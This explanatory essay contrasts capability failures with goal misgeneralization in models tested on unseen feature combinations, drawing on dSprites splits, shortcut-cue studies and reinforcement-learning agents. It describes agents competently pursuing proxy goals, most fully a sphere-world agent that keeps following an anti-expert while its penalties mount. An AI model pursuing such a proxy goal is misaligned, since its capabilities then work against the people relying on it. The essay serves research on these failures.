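# Capability failure or competent pursuit of a wrong goal: reading failures on unseen combinations of features

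## Two ways to fail on an unseen combination of features

Compositional generalization is a machine-learning model's ability to handle familiar features in combinations not seen in training. For example, a model trained on red squares and blue circles may fail on a blue square in one of two ways. In a *capability failure*, the model is no longer competent under the new conditions. Its answers are wrong in no particular direction, or, if it controls a character in a game, the character wanders about or gets stuck. In *goal misgeneralization*, the model stays competent but pursues the wrong goal, typically one that coincided with the intended goal throughout training. Both failures lower test scores, but they need different repairs, and a competent model pursuing the wrong goal can do more harm than an incompetent one.

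Much of the evidence comes from toy images and simple simulated worlds, because the experimenter sets every feature in them and knows exactly which combinations were in the training data.

### What counts as an unseen combination

*dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) is a common source of toy images, each showing a single flat shape. The images were generated from six *factors of variation*, which are properties that a program can adjust independently. Shape takes 3 values (square, ellipse, heart), scale takes 6, orientation 40, and horizontal and vertical position 32 each. The sixth factor, colour, is always white. The collection contains every combination exactly once, for a total of 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images, each 64 pixels square. Anyone who wants to set colour against shape has to tint the shapes or draw new ones.

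An experimenter creates an unseen combination by withholding part of this grid from training. In a simple case from *Symbolic Disentangled Representations for Images* (2024), the training images include no square with a horizontal position above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. This excludes one of the three shapes at half of the positions, or 122,880 images. The training set still has many ellipses and hearts in that half of the picture and many squares in the other half, but squares in the excluded half appear only in the test.

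What makes this a test of combinations is that every part is familiar. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, state the condition in terms of *support*, the set of values that a distribution can produce. Write P for the training distribution, Q for the test distribution and z_k for the k-th component of the scene. The problem is compositional if

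supp P(z_k) = supp Q(z_k) for every k,

so that any value a component takes at test also occurred somewhere in training. If the experimenter had removed all three shapes from positions above 0.5, the condition would fail, and the model would have to extrapolate to places where it had never seen anything. A gap in the middle of the range would call for interpolation. A low score in either of those cases says little about combinations.

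Large pretrained models still had this problem in 2025. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) tested two such vision models, DINO and CLIP, and found that they performed above chance but imperfectly. In their controlled experiments, making the training data more diverse helped, but simply adding more data did not.

### Policies, rewards and what training leaves open

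When an image classifier gives a wrong label, it is often hard to say what goal it was pursuing. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the two failures are easier to tell apart in a system that acts, where capability roughly means understanding how the environment works and the goal is roughly what the system treats as rewarding.

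Such a system is an *agent*, a program that repeatedly observes a situation, takes an action, and observes the result. Its *policy* is the learned rule for choosing actions. In reinforcement learning, the environment returns a number, the *reward*, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. The agent isn't told which action was right. After training, researchers can freeze the policy and test it *out of distribution*, in conditions that the training data did not cover. An unseen combination of features is a fairly mild example of such conditions.

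Even an entirely correct reward may not determine what the agent will do out of distribution. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, explain that this is because two settings of a network's weights can do equally well on the training data but disagree on the test data. Which setting training finds depends on the model's biases and partly on luck, such as the random starting weights.

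Their smallest illustration needs no neural network. An assistant learns to book flights by fitting weights for cost, number of stops and flying at night to a user's past choices. It then picks the flight with the highest weighted sum. The user's true weights are (−1, −5, −3), so she likes cheap daytime flights and cares most about avoiding stops. In the first training example, she takes a non-stop night flight at a cost of 7 over a one-stop night flight at 4 and a one-stop daytime flight at 8. Her true weights give these three flights −10, −12 and −13. Weights of (1, −5, 2) give them 9, 1 and 3, so the same flight scores highest. The second training example has the same structure and also fits both sets of weights. An assistant that learned the second set would therefore match all her choices in training. On a new list of flights, it picks an expensive night flight that is the worst option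 for her.

### One agent, two changes

Shah and colleagues show both failures in a single agent. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) trained it, in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, to move through a simulated 3D world full of obstacles and visit coloured spheres in a particular cyclic order. The order changes at random between episodes, and the agent has to discover it. The agent always gets a reward of +1 for the first sphere it enters. After that, it gets +1 for the correct next sphere, −1 for an incorrect one, and 0 for re-entering the sphere it has just left. With five spheres, a random guess at the order has a one in twelve chance of being right, counting the reverse order as correct too.

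Guessing is therefore a poor strategy, but the agent trains alongside an expert, a scripted partner that visits the spheres in a correct order and drops out at unpredictable moments. The agent learns to follow the expert, remember the route and continue alone.

At test time, Shah and colleagues first flipped the agent's view vertically. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a capability failure. In the slides for their paper, Langosco and colleagues give another example, where a change of contrast corrupts what an agent sees in a platform game.

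In a separate test, with the view the right way up, Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with an *anti-expert*, a bot that always heads for an incorrect next sphere. The agent showed goal misgeneralization: it still navigated past the obstacles, but it followed the anti-expert and collected more and more negative reward. The agent receives its past reward as one of its observations, so its input contained evidence that something was wrong. Shah and colleagues would have preferred it to follow the anti-expert only until the first penalty, then break away and explore.

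Bhoopchand and colleagues had already noticed something similar. When a demonstrator showed the agent a wrong route and then left, the agent kept repeating that route, so it could still remember and navigate. This did not surprise them, because the agent had only ever encountered near-perfect experts. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, describe the behaviour as an example they did not design.

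The link with colours and shapes is fairly direct. The features "where the partner is going" and "which sphere gives the next reward" agreed whenever the partner was present in training, but they disagree when the partner is an anti-expert. The flipped view is new in a different way, because it changes the input itself but not the pairing between these features.

### When a failure counts as a wrong goal

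Shah and colleagues require three things of their examples of goal misgeneralization:

- The model behaves well in the training setting and then badly in the new one, with no further training in between.
- It has clear capabilities that it visibly retains in the new setting.
- Some goal fits what it does there: it achieves a near-optimal score on some non-trivial task.

The agent with the anti-expert meets all three conditions because it does poorly at visiting the spheres in order but very well at following the partner. The agent with the flipped view meets only the first. Without the word "non-trivial", one could credit the stuck agent with the goal of staying near the top of the map, which it does very well.

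The sphere agent may have been unable to work out the right order without a good guide, since Bhoopchand and colleagues report that it cannot solve the task with no bot present. This matters because published definitions differ on whether a model must be capable of the intended task for its failure to count as goal misgeneralization.

"Goal" here describes behaviour. Shah and colleagues call behaviour consistent with a goal in a given setting if it can be viewed as performing that task well there. In training, the sphere agent's behaviour is consistent both with visiting the spheres in the right order (the *intended goal*) and with following the partner (a *proxy goal*, which calls for nearly the same actions in training but different ones at test). With the anti-expert, its behaviour is consistent only with the proxy goal. The definition doesn't require the network to represent the goal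 internally or desire to achieve it. Langosco and colleagues add a formal test for whether behaviour is goal-directed, but it also relies on the agent's actions. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, also use a stronger notion, the internally represented goal, for a policy that consistently chooses behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured outcome. An experiment that records only actions and scores cannot establish that a policy has a goal in this stronger sense.

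A goal in the behavioural sense can also be partly right. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent on a grid earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. Shields earn nothing, but they destroy monsters. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, when monsters are almost always around, and tested it on 200-step episodes, which last long enough that the monsters are often gone. The agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. It did not ignore apples, so its behaviour fell between "always prefer shields" and the intended "prefer shields while there are monsters". Agents trained on 100-step episodes, who had therefore met shields without monsters, correctly switched to apples.

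### Why the difference matters

Shah and colleagues note that an agent in the sphere world that did nothing or acted at random would usually earn a reward of 0 or 1. An agent that follows the anti-expert earns a heavily negative reward, because it loses another point for every wrong sphere after the first. Its skill makes the score worse, since a clumsier follower would reach fewer spheres and lose fewer points. Langosco and colleagues argue more generally that although an incompetent agent can cause accidents, a capable agent with a wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

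Making a model more capable also affects the two failures differently. Ngo and colleagues describe a hypothetical policy that plans with two learned parts. One part predicts which state will follow from each action, and the other predicts how much reward each state will bring. The policy takes the sequence of actions with the highest predicted reward. If the first part is poor, the plans do not work, and better predictions of consequences will probably help. But if the reward predictions are systematically biased, better predictions of consequences make the policy more effective at reaching the wrong outcome, and the result can get worse. An engineer who responds to a low test score by making the model generally more capable may therefore fix the problem or worsen it. For the sphere agent, Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training with a variety of experts, including noisy ones and ones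 with different objectives. This addresses whom the agent follows, which practice at navigation would not do.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) study a closely related question in large language models in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They ran each model on the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into *bias*, a consistent lean towards some wrong outcome, and *variance*, the scatter between attempts. Across the reasoning models they tested, variance made up a larger share of the error the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. They take this as evidence that failures on long, complex tasks will tend to be incoherent, with less consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. The measure is useful, but it does not quite separate capability failure from competent pursuit of a wrong goal, because an agent that lacks a capability can also fail consistently, for example by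 getting stuck in the same corner on every attempt.

When a model scores well on the combinations of features it trained on but much worse on new ones, it may have lost the ability to do the task, or it may now be doing a different task well.

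## Splits that hold out combinations, and the wrong outputs they produce

The simplest way to test a model on unseen combinations is a *held-out-combination split*, which leaves some combinations of features out of training. One such split of dSprites left out images with squares in the right half. These splits show what errors networks make when no other rule worked about as well in training as the intended one.

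### Three ways to withhold images

In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) compared three kinds of split on the same collections of images. For their *extrapolation* split of dSprites, they withheld the top of each range: the two largest of the 6 scales, the last 8 of the 40 orientations and the last 7 of the 32 positions on each axis. Images with any of these values went into the test set. For *interpolation*, they withheld the same number of values but spaced them through the range, so that the values just above and below each one appeared in training.

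In their held-out-combination split, which they call *composition*, a dSprites image went into training if it had one of the first 4 orientations, or one of the first 3 positions on either axis. The remaining images, 36/40 × 29/32 × 29/32 ≈ 74% of the total, formed the test set. The training set still includes every orientation and every position, but it includes objects in the middle of the picture at only 4 of the 40 orientations. This split is much harsher than withholding the right-hand squares, which removes one image in six. All three splits leave roughly 30% of the images for training.

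Schott and colleagues did not split along shape, because shapes have no natural order. So their results don't cover new pairings of a shape with a position or a colour.

### How far the scores fell

They trained more than 2,000 models, covering 17 approaches. Four approaches learn a compressed description of the images with few or no labels, ten are networks that learn directly from labels, and three are networks that had already learned from large collections of photographs. The task was to read off the value of every factor in an image. The score for factor i is

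R²_i = 1 − MSE_i / σ_i²,

where MSE_i is the mean squared error on the test images and σ_i² is the variance of the factor over the whole dataset. A perfect reader scores 1. One that always answers with the factor's average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

The table gives some of their scores, multiplied by 100. In each cell, the first number comes from a random split and the second from new combinations. Shapes3D shows a coloured object in a coloured room, and MPI3D consists of photographs of objects on a robotic finger.

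| Network | dSprites | Shapes3D | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 81.1 / −10.6 | 100.0 / 99.8 | 97.0 / 3.5 |
| Convolutional | 82.3 / 33.1 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.8 / 34.7 |
| CoordConv | 94.7 / 67.7 | 100.0 / 99.3 | 98.6 / 27.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 92.7 / 56.5 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 26.3 |
| DenseNet | 92.2 / 65.4 | 100.0 / 99.3 | 100.0 / 44.0 |

The same network can lose nothing on one dataset and most of its score on another. Schott and colleagues suspect that Shapes3D is easy because its floor, walls and object are always in about the same place, so a network can read each colour from a fixed spot. In MPI3D, the withheld combinations pair the finger's positions on two axes, and a network has to find the object before it can read its other features.

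Some of the error on dSprites comes from the images themselves, since a square looks the same after a quarter turn. When Schott and colleagues restricted rotations to less than 90 degrees, scores on new combinations still depended on the architecture. CoordConv, a convolutional network that also receives the coordinates of each pixel, scored 99.1 and DenseNet scored 97.6, but an ordinary convolutional network scored only 53.3. Some networks can therefore do well on new combinations, although no model handled all the splits.

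### Errors outside the familiar range

To see where the errors came from, Schott and colleagues selected test images in which exactly one factor had a value missing from training. Such images exist only in the interpolation and extrapolation splits, because every value appears in training when only combinations are held out. The findings below therefore come from those two splits, although people often cite them as findings about new combinations.

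The networks still read the other factors nearly as accurately as on a random split, though with much more variation between models. Most of the lost score came from the one unfamiliar factor. For that factor, Schott and colleagues computed

r = |prediction − training mean| / |true value − training mean|.

In an invented example, a network is trained on images with horizontal positions spread evenly from 0 to 0.8, so the training mean is 0.4. It is then shown a heart at position 0.9. If the network outputs 0.7, then r = (0.7 − 0.4)/(0.9 − 0.4) = 0.6. A correct output of 0.9 would give r = 1, and an output of 0.4 would give r = 0.

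In the extrapolation tests, few values of r reached 1, and Schott and colleagues concluded that the models regress towards the training mean. But the ratio is a little ambiguous. A network that got stuck at the edge of its familiar range and answered 0.8 would have r = 0.8 without any particular pull towards the mean. An answer of 0.1, on the wrong side of the mean, would also give r = 0.6. The ratio most clearly supports the conclusion that the answers stay closer to familiar values than they should.

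Different networks also made similar mistakes. On dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D, the correlation between the outputs of any two models on the unfamiliar factor was at least 0.57. The correlation between the models' outputs and the true values was −0.48 or lower, so the outputs tended to fall as the true values rose.

### Squares that turn into ellipses

Errors on new combinations of familiar values are easiest to see in an *autoencoder*, a network in which an encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called the code, and a decoder redraws the image from that code. In a *disentangled* code, each number tracks a single factor, such as position or size. Many researchers hoped that disentangled codes would prevent these errors by letting the decoder combine familiar values freely.

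Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested this with an easy split and a hard one. For the easy split, they divided each of five dSprites factors into three ranges, giving 3⁵ = 243 cells, and withheld the cell containing small ellipses in one corner at certain rotations. All the autoencoders redrew these correctly. For the hard split, they withheld all squares in the right half of the picture, whatever their size, vertical position or rotation, and all the autoencoders failed. Those with entangled codes tended to draw a blob in the right place, while those with more disentangled codes drew the most similar shape that had appeared there in training. Even a decoder that received the true factor values directly could not draw the missing squares.

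The encoder fails as well. Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, examined the codes that trained encoders assign to withheld images. The codes for right-hand squares had shifted towards those of combinations from training. The drawings typically had the right position but the wrong shape, such as an ellipse instead of a square. On Shapes3D, where the withheld images showed a pill shape in blues and purples, the models got the colour right but might draw a sphere. An encoder trained on the true factor values, without having to draw images, made the same kind of error. Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, also tested without a decoder, for example by checking whether a network that had learned to identify blue squares, blue circles and yellow squares could identify yellow circles. Existing disentanglement models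 were generally poor at such tasks.

In the 2022 experiments, the autoencoders correctly drew rooms with withheld pairings of floor and wall colour. Montero and colleagues argue that the difficulty of a withheld combination depends on whether its factors determine the same pixels. Floor and wall colours occupy separate regions, so a network can learn each on its own, but a shape and its position together determine whether a pixel is black or white, so the network has to learn how they combine. This explanation also fits the near-perfect Shapes3D scores in the table above, where most of the split factors were colours of separate surfaces.

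Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024), in *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, got much better results with Slot Attention, a network that divides an image among several "slots" and redraws each one separately. On withheld colours of the pill shape, its squared error was 9.76, against 180.34 for an ordinary autoencoder. Drawings with an error below 20 are usually indistinguishable from the original. The network did less well when they withheld half of the heart's rotations. Its drawings seemed to have the right shape at the right angle, but the details were wrong. The researchers suspected this was because the dip of a heart at a new angle is a small pattern that the network had never had to draw.

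To check, they built a dataset of pentominoes, shapes made of five square blocks, whose outlines contain only straight lines and right angles. A simplified one-slot model successfully redrew the shapes in withheld rotations, with an error of 2.15 compared with 10.55 for an ordinary autoencoder. But when they trained a classifier to name the shape from the model's codes, its accuracy was 97.7% on familiar combinations and 49.9% on new ones. The model could therefore redraw shapes from codes that the classifier often misidentified. They ran only one training seed per test, so the exact figures may not be stable, but the gap is large enough that the drawings alone are not a safe basis for judging the model.

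### Why the parts don't add up

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, worked out how such errors can arise in *kernel models*, which are simple enough to analyse exactly and approximate neural networks under certain conditions. A kernel model answers a new input by comparing it with every training example:

f(x) = Σ a_i K(x, x_i),

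where K measures the similarity of two inputs and training sets the weights a_i. Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that similarity depends only on how many components two inputs share. A red circle is then exactly as similar to a blue circle as to a red square.

They prove that such a model can only add up values that it attached in training to single components and to combinations of components. With two components, its answer on a training input has the form

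f(x) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂).

The last term is specific to one pair and lets the model fit any training data. An unseen pair has no such term, so the model computes only f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂).

Some tasks are impossible on these terms. One example is a task where the model must give a high output when two items belong to the same group and a low one otherwise. For items a and b from different groups, the sum for (a, a) plus the sum for (b, b) always equals the sum for (a, b) plus the sum for (b, a), because the same four values appear on each side. The outputs for matching pairs therefore can't all be higher than those for mismatched pairs. The model can learn its training pairs perfectly and still be unable to extend the rule to new pairs.

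The model can do other tasks, but its answers are distorted. Suppose it has to add two numbers between −4 and 4, and it trains only on pairs in which at least one number is 0. Suppose also that its internal representation gives a weight of 0.4 to each single number and 0.2 to the pair. Training finds the solution with the smallest weights, which spreads the answer across all the available features. For the training pair (3, 0), the model splits the answer 3 in the ratio 0.4 to 0.2, so the number 3 contributes 2 and the pair contributes 1. For the new pair (3, 3), each 3 contributes 2 and the unseen pair contributes nothing, so the model answers 4 instead of 6.

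Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a *memorization leak*. For their whole family of addition tasks, the model multiplies the correct answer by

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S),

where S is the weight on a single component and p is the number of values that training pairs with every other value. Here S = 0.4 and p = 1, so m = 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. With p = 3, m rises to about 0.86. They then trained convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers to add values assigned to pairs of images. The answers to new pairs were again compressed by a roughly constant factor, and more training pairs generally reduced the compression.

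The third failure is a *shortcut bias*. Each input has a context and two features, each feature belongs to category 1 or 2, and the context determines which feature gives the answer. Lippl and Stachenfeld's hardest split withheld every input with feature 1 in category 2 and feature 2 in category 1. For the remaining category pairs, (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 2), the right answers are 1, 1 and 2 in context 1, and 1, 2 and 2 in context 2. A model that ignores the features and answers with the context number is therefore right in four of the six cases, and it can memorize the other two. This rule is wrong on every withheld input. A kernel model scored either 100% or 0% at test, depending on its internal representation, and the deep networks did worse than chance. With smaller withheld blocks, the deep networks did better than chance.

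### More images, more variety, larger models

Training on a wider variety of combinations has the best record as a remedy. Uselis and colleagues took two factors with n values each and varied how many of the n × n combinations they included in training. With less than about 10% of the combinations, accuracy on the rest was no better than guessing. With 25–75%, it reached 60–80%, and above that it passed 90% on most of their datasets. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers selected the version of each network that scored best on the test combinations.

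The evidence that more images of the same kind don't help is weaker than it looks. In one experiment, quadrupling the training set still left accuracy on new combinations 60–80% lower than on familiar ones. But the experiment used a correlated split, where each value of one feature appeared with only one value of the other, as if all squares were red and all circles blue. A network can't learn from more red squares whether a label refers to colour or shape.

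The networks that generalized well had nearly additive codes, so the code for a red square was roughly a vector for "red" plus a vector for "square". Uselis and colleagues prove that, with exactly additive codes and independent vectors, two combinations per value are enough to get all the others right. Large pretrained models only partly have this structure. CLIP did best on colours and DINOv2 on shapes, but neither was reliable on everything. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) reports similar structure across the CLIP and SigLIP families, and finds that it correlates with higher accuracy on unseen combinations.

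Results on model size are mixed. Redhardt and colleagues suggested in 2025 that larger models generalize better to new combinations. *COGITAO* (2025), a set of visual reasoning tasks, tests this on models of 1, 5 and 25 million parameters and finds no significant improvement with size. All three models are tiny by current standards, so this is weak evidence about large models. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) reviews work on larger vision models and concludes that scale alone has not solved the problem, since accuracy still drops on unseen combinations and depends on how frequent and varied the concepts were in pretraining.

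As of 2026, training on a broad range of combinations removes most of these errors in toy images, but increasing model size or the amount of data has not reliably removed them in the vision models tested. None of these experiments used the strongest general-purpose models of late 2026, which may make such errors much less often.

### Systematic errors without an aim

The errors on these splits have clear patterns. Squares turn into ellipses, sums shrink by a constant factor, and separately trained networks go wrong in the same direction. These patterns alone don't show that the networks are pursuing a different goal, because a limit on capability can also produce consistent errors. For example, a bathroom scale that stops at 120 kg gives too low a reading for every heavier person.

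An error is *systematic* if one can predict it from the input. To be *aimed*, the wrong outputs must also amount to doing some other task well. The adding model shows that an error can be systematic without being aimed. Its answers on unseen pairs are predictable because they are exactly two thirds of the correct ones, and the missing third is the part of the sum that training had attached to particular pairs. A goal of computing two thirds of every sum would not fit the model's behavior, since it computes the whole sum on its training pairs.

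A better argument for the wrong-goal reading is that the networks keep much of their competence. The autoencoder that draws an ellipse when given a square on the right still puts the shape in the correct place. In Uselis and colleagues' basic tests, at least one factor in each dataset lost only 3–17% of its accuracy on new combinations, while others lost far more. These networks may therefore still be skilled but doing something slightly different from what their designers wanted.

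Shah and colleagues' three conditions for goal misgeneralization are a fair test of this. The autoencoder meets the first, since it does well in training and badly on the new images. I think it also meets the second, at least partly, because it visibly still locates shapes in the new images, and that is a real capability.

The third condition requires a non-trivial task on which the model scores nearly optimally in the new setting. The best candidate is "draw the most similar familiar picture", which describes the more disentangled autoencoders fairly well. But the intended goal predicts the same drawing. Training rewarded these networks for matching the input pixel by pixel, and a network with that goal that can only produce ellipses and hearts where the square belongs will also draw whichever is closer to the square. Supporting the wrong-goal reading would require an image for which the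 network can draw the right shape but draws a familiar one anyway. If anything, the codes suggest a capability failure. In the 2022 experiments, encoders that learned from the true factor values produced much more scattered codes for withheld combinations than for familiar ones, as one would expect from a network that reads the image badly.

The agent that followed the anti-expert used its navigation skill to reach the wrong spheres. The autoencoder can still position shapes correctly, but that ability plays no part in turning a square into an ellipse, so its error looks like a capability failure confined to one factor.

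### What a held-out combination cannot reveal

Suppose that a network is trained to name the shape in each dSprites image, and that the training set has no squares on the right but equal numbers of every other combination of shape (square, ellipse or heart) and side. A rule that uses only position can be right for at most one in three images on the left and one in two on the right, which comes to 40% of the training images. Always answering "ellipse" does just as well. A network that had learned to answer by position alone would therefore have failed in training.

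This split therefore supplies no proxy goal. If the network calls a right-hand square an ellipse, the mistake can't show that it follows position rather than shape. Even a network that scores perfectly might well have followed position if it had trained on images in which position and shape always agreed.

A split can accidentally create a partial rival, as with the context that gave the right answer in two thirds of the training cases. Testers can check for this by measuring how well each factor alone predicts the label in the training set. Accuracy below chance on the withheld combinations is another warning sign. In one of Uselis and colleagues' tests, with three values per factor and one partner withheld for each, accuracy on coloured digits fell from nearly perfect to roughly 22%, where guessing would give 33%. The network had probably learned which digits go with each colour and used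 the colour as evidence against the right answer. Even there, colour ruled out one digit and left two, so it did not point to a single wrong answer.

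## Splits in which two features always agree, and which one a classifier follows

In a *correlated split*, two features always agree in the training data. If every square is red and every ellipse is green, for example, a network can name every training shape correctly from colour alone, so colour can serve as a proxy goal. A feature that a model can use to produce its answer is a *cue*, and test images in which the cues disagree show which one the network learned to follow.

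### How to build the split

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, built such a split from dSprites. They first drew every image in four colours (white, red, green and blue), which made 2,949,120 images. They also gave the same orientation label to angles at which a shape looks identical.

They then gave every cue the same number of classes, L, so that none would have an advantage. Shape has only three values, so they set L = 3 and reduced colour, scale and orientation to three classes each.

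Next they paired the classes. The first colour, shape, scale and orientation always appear together, in images labelled 1. The second classes appear together under label 2, and the third under label 3. Four cues with three classes each make 3⁴ = 81 combinations, and the training set contains only three of them. Researchers also call this a *diagonal* split, because with only two cues the training images lie along the diagonal of a square grid of combinations. The object's position varies freely because it is not one of the cues being compared.

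At test, the network sees all the combinations, and the researchers score the same answers once for each cue. For cue k, the accuracy of a network f is

acc_k(f) = (1/L^K) Σ Pr[f(X) = i_k],

where K is the number of cues, i_k is the class of cue k in the image X, and the sum runs over all L^K combinations. A network that always answers with the colour's class has a colour accuracy of 1. Its shape accuracy is 1/L, because for any given colour, exactly one of the L shapes has the same class number. The same goes for scale and orientation. It follows that no network can score 100% on two cues at once.

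### A grid of nine cells

Suppose the training set contains red squares (label 1), green ellipses (label 2) and blue hearts (label 3), and the designer wants the classifier to name the shape. The other six combinations do not appear in training. For a red ellipse, a classifier that follows shape answers 2, and one that follows colour answers 1. The table gives the percentage scores of five imaginary classifiers.

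| Classifier | Shape, all 9 cells | Colour, all 9 cells | Shape, 6 new cells | Colour, 6 new cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows colour | 33 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Follows shape | 100 | 33 | 100 | 0 |
| Guesses at random | 33 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Has memorized the training pairs and guesses on new ones | 56 | 56 | 33 | 33 |
| Has memorized the training pairs and gives the leftover label on new ones | 33 | 33 | 0 | 0 |

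The colour-follower and the random guesser both have 33% shape accuracy over the whole grid, so a designer who checks only that figure can't distinguish them. Their colour scores show that the colour-follower is doing a different task perfectly (100%), while the random guesser can do neither task (33%).

It also helps to measure accuracy without the training cells. The colour-follower names the shape correctly only on the diagonal, where colour and shape agree. On the six new cells its shape accuracy is 0%, compared with 33% for the guesser. A score that far below chance rules out guessing, but it isn't enough to identify what the network is doing instead. The classifier in the last row also scores 0% on shape, because on each new cell it gives the one label that matches neither the colour nor the shape.

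A random guesser would already have failed in training, so a capability failure in a real experiment would look more like the memorizer that guesses on new pairs. Over the whole grid, that network scores 56% on shape, which is better than the colour-follower. A tester therefore can't tell the two kinds of failure apart from the score on the intended cue alone, and also needs the score on each rival cue.

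With only two classes, every answer on a new cell matches either the colour or the shape. A network that guesses would score 50% on both, and so would one that follows colour in half of the images and shape in the other half. With three or more classes, some answers can match neither cue. A network that guesses will often give such answers, but one that reads its cues correctly never will.

### Colour comes first

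Scimeca and colleagues trained three types of network on their diagonal set: a fully connected network, a 20-layer convolutional network (ResNet20), and a Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a series of patches. They trained each type ten times from different random starting weights. Colour accuracy was near 100% for all three types. Accuracy on the other cues fell to 33.3% for the fully connected network and the Vision Transformer, as the formula predicts for a network that follows only colour. ResNet20 also relied somewhat on scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers left colour out of the comparison, scale became the dominant cue.

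They repeated the test on photographs of faces, with two classes each for ethnicity, gender and age. The networks tended to rely most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but none of these cues fully explained their perfect accuracy on the familiar combinations. The researchers suspect that the networks also used an unlabelled cue.

The preference for colour is hard to shift. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) trained 100 ResNet-18 networks on the diagonal set, and every one followed colour. They also trained further groups of 100 with an added reward for disagreeing with each other on images of new combinations. In the most successful group, 84 networks still followed colour and 13 followed scale. Even this may overstate the change, because some of the 16 networks that no longer followed colour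 may simply have become worse at everything. The researchers assigned each network to the cue it scored highest on, however low the score, and the group's average accuracy on familiar combinations was only 73%, compared with 100% without the added reward.

### Why simple cues have an advantage

All the cues in a diagonal split predict the label equally well, so the preference has to come from the networks, the training method or the cues themselves. Scimeca and colleagues explain it by how common each kind of solution is. Many settings of a network's weights fit the diagonal data perfectly, and some produce a colour-follower while others produce an orientation-follower. If the colour-followers take up far more of the space of possible weights, training is more likely to end at one.

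To test this, they first made networks that followed each cue, by training them on all the combinations, labelled by that cue alone. They then nudged each network's weights in a random direction and retrained it on the diagonal data. Colour-followers went back to colour even after a large nudge. Networks that followed shape, scale or orientation gradually turned into colour-followers as the nudges grew. They also traced a path through the space of weights from a colour-follower to an orientation-follower, along which every network fits the diagonal data. Networks on this path followed colour until close to the orientation end.

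The reason for the imbalance, on their account, is that colour is simpler. They measured complexity by finding the smallest ResNet20 that could learn the labels for a cue with less than 1% error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation defeated even the largest network they tried, which had 273,000. An existing theoretical result connects this with the number of solutions. If one picks a network's weights at random, the probability of getting a particular function f is at most about

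2^(−a·C(f) + b),

where C(f) is the length of the shortest description of f, and a > 0 and b are constants. Each additional bit of description therefore lowers the ceiling by a factor of 2^a.

The explanation is plausible, but it rests on only four cues, and the number of parameters is a rough stand-in for description length. The formula also describes random weights, whereas these networks were trained. And the measures don't agree perfectly. In the nudging experiment, shape was more stable than scale, although scale is simpler and ResNet20 used it more.

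Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, offer a way to predict which feature a classifier will follow without first training it. They drew ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, and made either shape and colour or shape and texture agree perfectly in the training images. After training, they froze the network and trained a *decoder*, a single linear layer, to predict each feature from the network's internal activity. Colour was much easier to decode than shape when those two agreed, and shape was easier than texture when those two agreed. The order was the same in untrained networks. A researcher can therefore run images through an untrained network and treat the features that are easiest to decode as the ones a classifier will most likely follow.

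A classifier can follow a feature that predicts the label imperfectly, even when a better predictor is available. In another of their experiments, the inputs were strings of 32 ones and zeros. Half of each string contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract. The other half contained a hard one, which depends on whether certain digits differ from each other, so no digit is informative by itself. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the network relied on the easy feature even when it matched only 80% of the time. Designers who check only for features that agree with the label in every training example could therefore miss one that the network follows.

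Newer work links this preference to learning speed. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) treats shortcuts as features that networks learn early. In that paper, a shortcut's "availability" increased with its correlation to the correct label. The shortcut's availability was higher than the correct label's when the network learned the shortcut faster. The measure can miss a shortcut if the network learns another one first.

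### Cue preference in more recent studies

In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied how completely the cues agreed in training images of handwritten digits filled with textures. They used ten image encoders with fixed weights, most of them pretrained, and fitted a simple classifier to the output of each to name the digit. In the test images, the digit and the texture always indicated different answers. The last column of the table is the remainder after the two columns before it.

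| Training images in which texture matches digit | Accuracy on familiar pairings | Conflict: names the digit | Conflict: follows texture | Conflict: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 61.7% | 58.9% | 5.1% | 36.0% |
| 50% | 86.1% | 50.5% | 17.4% | 32.1% |
| 75% | 91.2% | 38.3% | 31.3% | 30.4% |
| 100% | 98.7% | 0.5% | 97.5% | 2.0% |

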